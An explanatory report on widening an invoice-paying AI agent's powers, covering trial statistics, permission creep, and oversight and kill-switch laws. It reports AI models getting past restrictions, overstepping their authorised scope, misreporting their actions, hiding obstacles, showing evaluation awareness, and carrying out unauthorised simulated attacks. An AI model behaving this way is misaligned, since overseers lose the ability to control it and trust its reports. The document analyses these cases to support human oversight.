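Suppose the invoice agent has sent 300 payments and the clerk has found no mistakes. The owner is considering raising the agent's limits or dropping the clerk's daily check. Whether either change is wise depends on how strong the evidence from those 300 payments is, and on whether later payments will be like them.

### What a clean record proves

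If an agent gets each payment wrong with probability p, and the payments are independent, its chance of making n payments without a mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of making 300 payments without an error, so an agent that has done so probably fails less often than that. The rule comes from setting the chance of n trials without a failure, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p. The result is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

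At 500 payments a month, the office would need to wait this long:

| Failure rate to rule out | Wrong payments at that rate | Clean payments needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60 a year | 300 | 18 days |
| 1 in 333 | 18 a year | 1,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1,500 | 4 a year | 4,500 | 9 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 20 months | 30,000 | 5 years |

Safeguards that reduce the cost of a failure also shorten the trial. Without a hold on payments, about four extra losses a year would cancel out the benefit of the new power, so the office would need nine months of clean payments to show that it was worthwhile. If a 24-hour hold caught 80% of wrong payments, the office could tolerate about 18 wrong payments a year, and two months of clean payments would be enough.

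The rule of three assumes that every failure is noticed. If the clerk spots only 13.6% of wrong payments, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, then 300 payments with no known mistakes show only that the failure rate is below about 7%. The office could get a better estimate by comparing a sample of payments with the suppliers' statements.

Payments aren't fully independent either. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoices will probably misread them every month. If the 300 payments went to 40 suppliers, they amount to about 40 trials for this kind of mistake, and the limit is 7.5% instead of 1%.

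The owner also shouldn't restart the count after each mistake, because an agent that gets 1% of payments wrong will eventually make 300 correct ones in a row, on average after about 1,940 payments, or four months. With one mistake in n payments, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the office would need about 470 payments instead of 300 to show an error rate below 1%.

### Why the record may not carry over

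Widening an agent's powers exposes it to new situations. If the office raises the limit per payment from €5,000 to €60,000, the agent will handle large invoices, some of which may come in instalments or follow a deposit. It could have a perfect record on small invoices without ever having had to subtract a deposit.

Severe failures can also be too rare to appear in a trial. Suppose one payment in 10,000 causes a failure that costs the office its full daily limit of €40,000. That would cost €2,000 a month on average, four times what the agent saves in the clerk's time. Yet 97% of trials with 300 payments would include no such failure. The office could have the agent process the last five years' invoices without sending money, which would quickly provide 30,000 test cases. But these would contain only past suppliers and past frauds, so the office still needs a limit on how much one failure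 can cost.

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability developers call evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Such signs don't prove that a model behaves worse outside tests, but they make good test results harder to trust. The office can reduce the problem by giving the agent the same "send payment" tool during the trial and afterwards, and letting the payment software decide whether money moves.

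The vendor may also replace the model, and the old model's record is then weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Two cases at OpenAI in 2026 show how a newer model can fail where an older one did not.

### The long-horizon model that OpenAI suspended

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access and monitored its use. The model then failed in ways the company's tests had not covered, and OpenAI suspended access.

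In one case, the model was working on a public contest for training small language models. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to publish them on GitHub. OpenAI's restrictions should have blocked this, but the model found a way past them after about an hour. Earlier models had given up at the same point, so the restrictions had appeared to work partly because no earlier model had been persistent enough to find the weakness.

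In another case, the model took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together led to something OpenAI would not have approved. A check on individual actions can miss this, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole session. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and turned the failures into new tests.

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

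The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the failures it knew about, but it can't show how the model would behave in new situations. The weeks without a serious incident are hard to interpret without the number of sessions, since the rule of three depends on it. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers also need monitoring and the ability to pause a model or return to an older one.

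### The upgrade that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its public model GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within what the user had authorised. Later that month, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one covering authorised scope and the other whether the model reported its actions accurately. The model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become less likely to abandon a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within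 limits.

The same trade-off could affect the invoice agent. An older model might leave an invoice unpaid when the ledger has no account number for the supplier. A more persistent one might search old emails for a number and use it. The owner would see fewer unpaid invoices and might take this for an improvement.

The result also depends on which limits a test covers. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra better at staying within scope, but that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute. An office that relied on the vendor's overall description could therefore miss the behaviour that mattered to it.

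Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, said the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A business that uses an agent's reports to decide whether to trust it should therefore also check what the agent did.

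### A grant in four stages

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, starting with tightly limited pilots on clearly defined tasks, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. For the accounts office, this could mean four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Conditions for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records what it would pay while the clerk works as before | 300 invoices with no serious difference from the clerk's payments |
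| Draft | Prepares payments for the clerk to check and send | 1,000 drafts with no wrong payment, and software that enforces the limits |
| Act with approval | Sends payments that the clerk has approved | 1,000 more without an error, a clerk who catches planted false payments, and a successful stop drill |
| Act within limits | Sends payments after the 24-hour hold, up to €5,000 each and €40,000 a day | A new decision for each higher limit |

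The invoice agent already drafts payments, so it can start at the second stage. Its past drafts also count as trials if the office kept a record of the clerk's corrections and still uses the same model.

Requiring 1,000 drafts without an error is strict, because even an agent that averages one error per 1,000 drafts would pass only 37% of the time. The office could instead allow one error and extend the trial to about 1,600 drafts, which would support the same conclusion about the failure rate. But it should not allow any error that shows the agent ignoring a limit, such as an attempt to edit the approved supplier list.

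Reducing the agent's powers should be much easier than widening them. Requiring approval again for a month would cost the office up to €500 of the clerk's time, whereas one lost payment of average size costs €1,500. The change is worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of preventing such a loss, even before anyone knows what went wrong.

The office also needs a rule for minor errors, or it might change the agent's stage every few weeks. An agent with an acceptable error rate of one in 333 payments makes 1.5 errors a month on average. If the office moved agents down after five errors in a month, this agent would reach that limit in about 2% of months, while an agent with a 1% error rate would reach it in 56%. A payment to an unapproved account should move the agent down immediately.

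After a withdrawal, the agent's old record isn't enough to justify restoring the power. The office could follow OpenAI's example by turning the failure into a test, changing whatever allowed it to happen, and running the test again. It should then restore the power at a lower limit. It also needs to keep the clerk in practice at sending payments by hand, because the office will find it hard to withdraw a power it can't manage without.

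### Changes that need a new decision

The owner approved a particular agent, with particular permissions and safeguards. The office should decide again if any of these changes:

- The vendor replaces or updates the model.
- The agent gets a new tool, a higher limit or a longer-lasting permission.
- Another agent gains access to records that the invoice agent uses.
- The work changes, for example because the office starts paying suppliers in another currency.
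- A safeguard becomes weaker, for example because the clerk goes on leave or the bank shortens the time for cancelling transfers.
- The vendor changes a default setting.

A change of default is easy to miss because nobody in the office has to do anything. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it switched users who had never chosen a setting but not customers who had pinned a different one. The switch may well have made those users safer, but an organisation that relied on its staff to approve each command would have lost that check without deciding to.

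The office doesn't need a new decision for every change. The existing decision still covers a busier month within the daily limit and a new supplier whom the clerk has added to the approved list. If every small change required a full review, the owner would soon start approving reviews without reading them.

### How permissions grow without a decision

Users also widen an agent's permissions themselves, often to avoid being interrupted. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed the agent to run an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent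 to allowing everything. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

62% of users had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, which ignores the broadest permission rules. But the rules stay in the user's settings and apply again if the user switches to another mode. Someone who wrote a rule for an afternoon's work could reactivate it months later without remembering it.

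Experience with an agent seems to have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The most experienced users may have been more trusting from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that each person's trust grew.

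The longest periods of uninterrupted work also grew. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that more capable models weren't the only cause. Typical turns stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

Anthropic thinks people were still overseeing the agent. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. This can work well for programming, where people can test the result before using it. But the clerk would usually interrupt a payment too late unless a hold or a rate limit slowed the agent down.

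In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 73% and that only 0.8% were irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement, so 73% is probably too high. People appeared to be involved less often in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

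In the accounts office, the agent's permissions could grow in small steps. The clerk might raise the payment limit to €10,000 for one urgent invoice and forget to lower it, or tick "don't ask again" for a regular supplier. To catch this, the office could keep a list of every permission, with the person who granted it, the reason and an expiry date. Once a month, the owner would compare the list with the actual settings and remove any permission that isn't on it. The owner should also consider removing permissions the agent hasn't used for three months, since they increase what it can do without saving any work.

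### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

One could imagine a further stage in which the agent has no limits at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that nobody should build such an agent. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same side. Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, distinguish five levels by how much of a program the model controls:

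| Level | What the model controls | Example in the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises an invoice |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Sorts invoices by department |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | Looks up a supplier |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Works through the month's invoices |
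| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own payment program |

One review of products and research covered benefits and risks to 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grew with autonomy, such as help with more kinds of task. But the risks to safety, security and privacy also grew, because people gave up more control. Developers of a less autonomous agent decide what code it can use, so they can, for example, block its contact with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could create security breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

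Mitchell and colleagues point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and they prefer agents that people keep some control over.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss several replies. Some researchers think that fully autonomous agents would help us understand human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities, to be fully autonomous, and hope that it would help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. This is a reasonable answer, since the hoped-for benefits seem to come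 mostly from the system's abilities, and people can limit what even a very capable system does. But human control has drawbacks when the person is slow or mistaken, and the review by Mitchell and colleagues doesn't measure how large those drawbacks would be.

Their paper also defines full autonomy in two different ways. In the introduction, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the table of levels it only has to create and run new code. Many ordinary coding agents meet the table's definition, including ones that work in a sealed test environment, and programmers find them useful. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is much more plausible under the introduction's narrower definition.

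The levels also don't measure how much harm an agent can do. The invoice agent would be a multi-step agent whether the clerk approved every payment or none. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead rank autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. On their scale, removing the clerk's approval would be a large change.

Anthropic argues instead that control depends on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. It thinks it is too early to require particular forms of oversight, and that making people approve every action would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its doubts about approving everything. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable ways to override an agent and to verify that it can't remove the limits people set, but they don't ask for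 approval of every action either.

The 1980 false alarm fits both views. Human control worked because people could compare independent sources, which a clerk who sees only the agent's summary can't do. It also worked because the computers couldn't act on the warning themselves. The accounts office can withdraw a power only as long as its agent can't restore it. An agent that can run any code with the office's credentials might be able to restore it, even if the agent has a clean record.

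## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few of the rules written for AI would bind the accounts office. Lawmakers have focused on companies that build the largest models and on uses that could harm people's safety or rights. Official guidance covers more of what an ordinary business does, but it is voluntary. The binding rules closest to the office's problem come from financial markets, where regulators dealt with fast trading software years before businesses used AI agents.

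### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
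- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who has to ask the owner before pressing "stop" might lack the required authority.

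These duties are already law but don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure. It has also postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the accounts office could let its agent send €40,000 a day without falling under Article 14. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that only ranked job applicants for the clerk. The Act sorts systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights, so it is a poor guide to how much money an agent could lose.

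Article 14 also sets no standard for how many mistakes a reviewer must catch. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. A court might still decide that such oversight isn't "effective".

### Limits and cancellation in trading law

Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Knight Capital broke, has applied since 2011 to brokers with direct access to a market. It requires automatic controls that refuse an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a set credit or capital limit. The controls must also refuse orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must generally control these checks itself rather than leave them to a customer, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

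The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied to investment firms since January 2018, are more specific about stopping:

- A person chosen by senior management must approve a trading algorithm before the firm uses it or substantially updates it.
- The firm must set limits in advance on what the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, and how many markets it can use.
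- After a set number of repeated trades, the system must disable itself until a designated person turns it back on.
- Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event that caused them.
- The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.

These rules apply whether or not the software uses AI. They resemble the office's plan, which sets limits outside the agent, requires a new decision after an update and includes a way to freeze the queue. The office could also adapt the third rule by having its payment software stop after, say, three payments to the same supplier in a day. This would catch some duplicates that have different invoice numbers.

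But a trading firm can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, though perhaps at a loss. The office has no similar way to reverse a payment to a stranger, so it has more reason to delay an action before it takes effect.

If the office is in the EU, the payment authentication rules discussed earlier also affect it through its bank. The owner should ask the bank whether it will accept payments sent by an agent and whose approval it requires.

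### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the US, members of both houses of Congress have proposed requiring AI companies to keep the means to shut down their models. The House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

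These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. They would also have to report four kinds of incident within 15 days:

- an AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
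- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action after determining that such an incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. The company would carry out any shutdown itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get neither a universal switch nor direct access to the company's servers.

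Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

Lieu argues that the government needs a proper procedure because it has already had to improvise one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models, which then went offline. He objects that this tool had no defined risk thresholds and left no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

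This is a good argument for having a procedure, but the procedure might not be fast enough. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials before giving an order, and the company would then have to act "as soon as practicable". Such an order could end an incident that lasted for days, but in one as short as Knight Capital's, the company would have to act without waiting for one.

The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack.

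If a shutdown order applied to the model behind the invoice agent, the accounts clerk would have to send payments by hand, perhaps with little warning. Payments the agent had already queued would still go out when their 24-hour holds ended, even though the government had just found a serious problem with the model. The payment software should therefore freeze the queue when the vendor shuts the model down.

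### The Senate bill and California's proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the US, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked the shortcut but didn't defeat the bill (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul feared that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

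A California law signed in 2025 requires developers of large models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what they must report. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend a shutdown requirement, along with other changes. The order didn't add the requirement itself. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down certain powerful models.

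The experts' report proposes letting California order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.

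Unlike the House bill, California's version could therefore apply before an incident occurs. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. None of these proposals is binding until the state legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes a law.

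### Would a legal kill switch work?

Critics doubt that a government could use such a power effectively. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason that officials very probably could not use the House bill to stop a cyberattack immediately (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also fears that companies would do only the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. The first objection is strong for fast incidents. The second is harder to judge, because a legal minimum can discourage the most careful companies while improving the least careful ones.

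A shutdown could cause harm by disrupting services that depend on the model. IT Brew also raises the question of whether the vendor or the company's head of technology should decide on a shutdown when the model is part of the company's software. The House bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the bill's milder measures should help limit disruption. But the bill leaves a business like the accounts office to prepare its own fallback.

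Gulf News observes that a provider's control over its own service doesn't extend to copies of a model that others run independently. If a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a copy can keep running it. The House bill would have officials consider this when deciding which companies and systems to cover, but gives them no way to recall the copies. A legal switch at the vendor would be a useful addition to the accounts office's own stop control, but couldn't replace it.

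### What six security agencies advise

The most detailed official advice for organisations that use agents comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Their joint guidance of May 2026 is non-binding and addresses governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

To control privileges, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. Agents should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. Software should check permission at every call, because an attacker can exploit permission granted at startup and never reviewed. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

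The agencies say the people who design or run the system should decide which actions need a person's approval, and never leave that choice to the agent. They want approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want software to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The guidance suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. Support for this is weaker, since models given the same information can miss the same cases. The guidance also recommends testing whether an agent can bypass human review, but gives no method for measuring how many harmful actions the reviewer catches.

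The agencies recommend that organisations classify actions by likely impact, probability and how easy they are to undo. They also recommend keeping earlier versions of a system so that operators can return to one that worked. Until security practices and standards mature, they say, organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Restoring an earlier version of the invoice agent would help after a bad update but wouldn't recover any lost money.

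The guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but it doesn't define either term. It also suggests considering other solutions, including dropping a task that has little value. Letting the agent draft payments for a clerk to check seems to fit this advice, but letting it send payments on its own probably doesn't, because it handles bank details and could lose €40,000 in a day.

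Other passages are more permissive and describe increasing an agent's autonomy in stages, with a person approving actions that are costly or hard to reverse. On that reading, the office could let its agent send payments the clerk has approved. There is still little support for removing the clerk's approval, however good the agent's record is.

### Singapore's frameworks and NIST's work on identity

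Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary too. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks for an agent and limit its tools and data before deploying it. It also recommends that they decide who is responsible and which actions need a person's approval, such as irreversible ones. The rest covers technical controls, testing and what users need to know. The framework puts more emphasis than most official advice on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

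Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has separate guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions. They call for controls in proportion to an institution's exposure and its use of AI, according to Wei You Pan's article in The Business Times. A second document, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, covers how institutions can authorise an agent's actions, record them and pass them to a person for review while the agent is working. Pan says there is still no single formula for judging whether a human checkpoint works. He wants evidence on how often reviewers catch serious problems or change an action, and how often they only add delay.

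In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organisations can identify agents and control their access. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, an early proposal for a project to adapt existing standards for logins and permissions to AI agents. The paper asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Noyan's and Parkinson's work left the same problem open.

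Two members of the House announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would expand NIST's role by asking it to develop ways to discover and control agents, and guidelines for organisations on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Unlike the kill-switch bills, it concerns the organisations that use agents as well as the companies that develop the models.

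### How the rules compare

| Question | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Trading rules | House bill | Joint guidance | Singapore's agentic framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How could it misread instructions? | Overseers must understand its limits | Not covered | Not covered | Set clear goals and list forbidden actions | Choose suitable tasks |
| What can it reach? | Not covered | Limits on orders and markets | Not covered | Narrow permissions and separate agents | Limits on tools and data |
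| Can its actions be undone? | A person can reverse its output | Firms can cancel unexecuted orders (EU) | Not covered | Classify actions by reversibility | Approval before irreversible actions |
| Who approves its actions? | Two people, for some biometric matches | Automatic checks on every order | Not covered | A person, for high-impact actions | A person, at chosen points |
| Can someone stop it? | Stop button or similar procedure | Immediate cancellation of orders (EU) | Developer must be able to shut it down | Interruption while it works | Plan for taking it offline |
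| When should its powers change? | Not covered | New approval after a major update (EU) | Restrictions after an incident | Expand in stages, and cut back after failures | Gradual rollout |

None of these documents limits the share of harmful actions that a human or model reviewer may miss. An organisation could follow all of them and still rely on a reviewer that approves most dangerous requests.

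The laws and guidance also set no maximum for the stop delay. The EU's trading rules come closest by requiring alerts within five seconds and immediate cancellation, but they set no time limit for a person to decide. The joint guidance recommends expanding an agent's powers in stages but doesn't specify how many successful actions justify the next stage.

The laws and guidance also don't specify how much an organisation may risk losing. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to set a limit in advance but lets them choose the amount.
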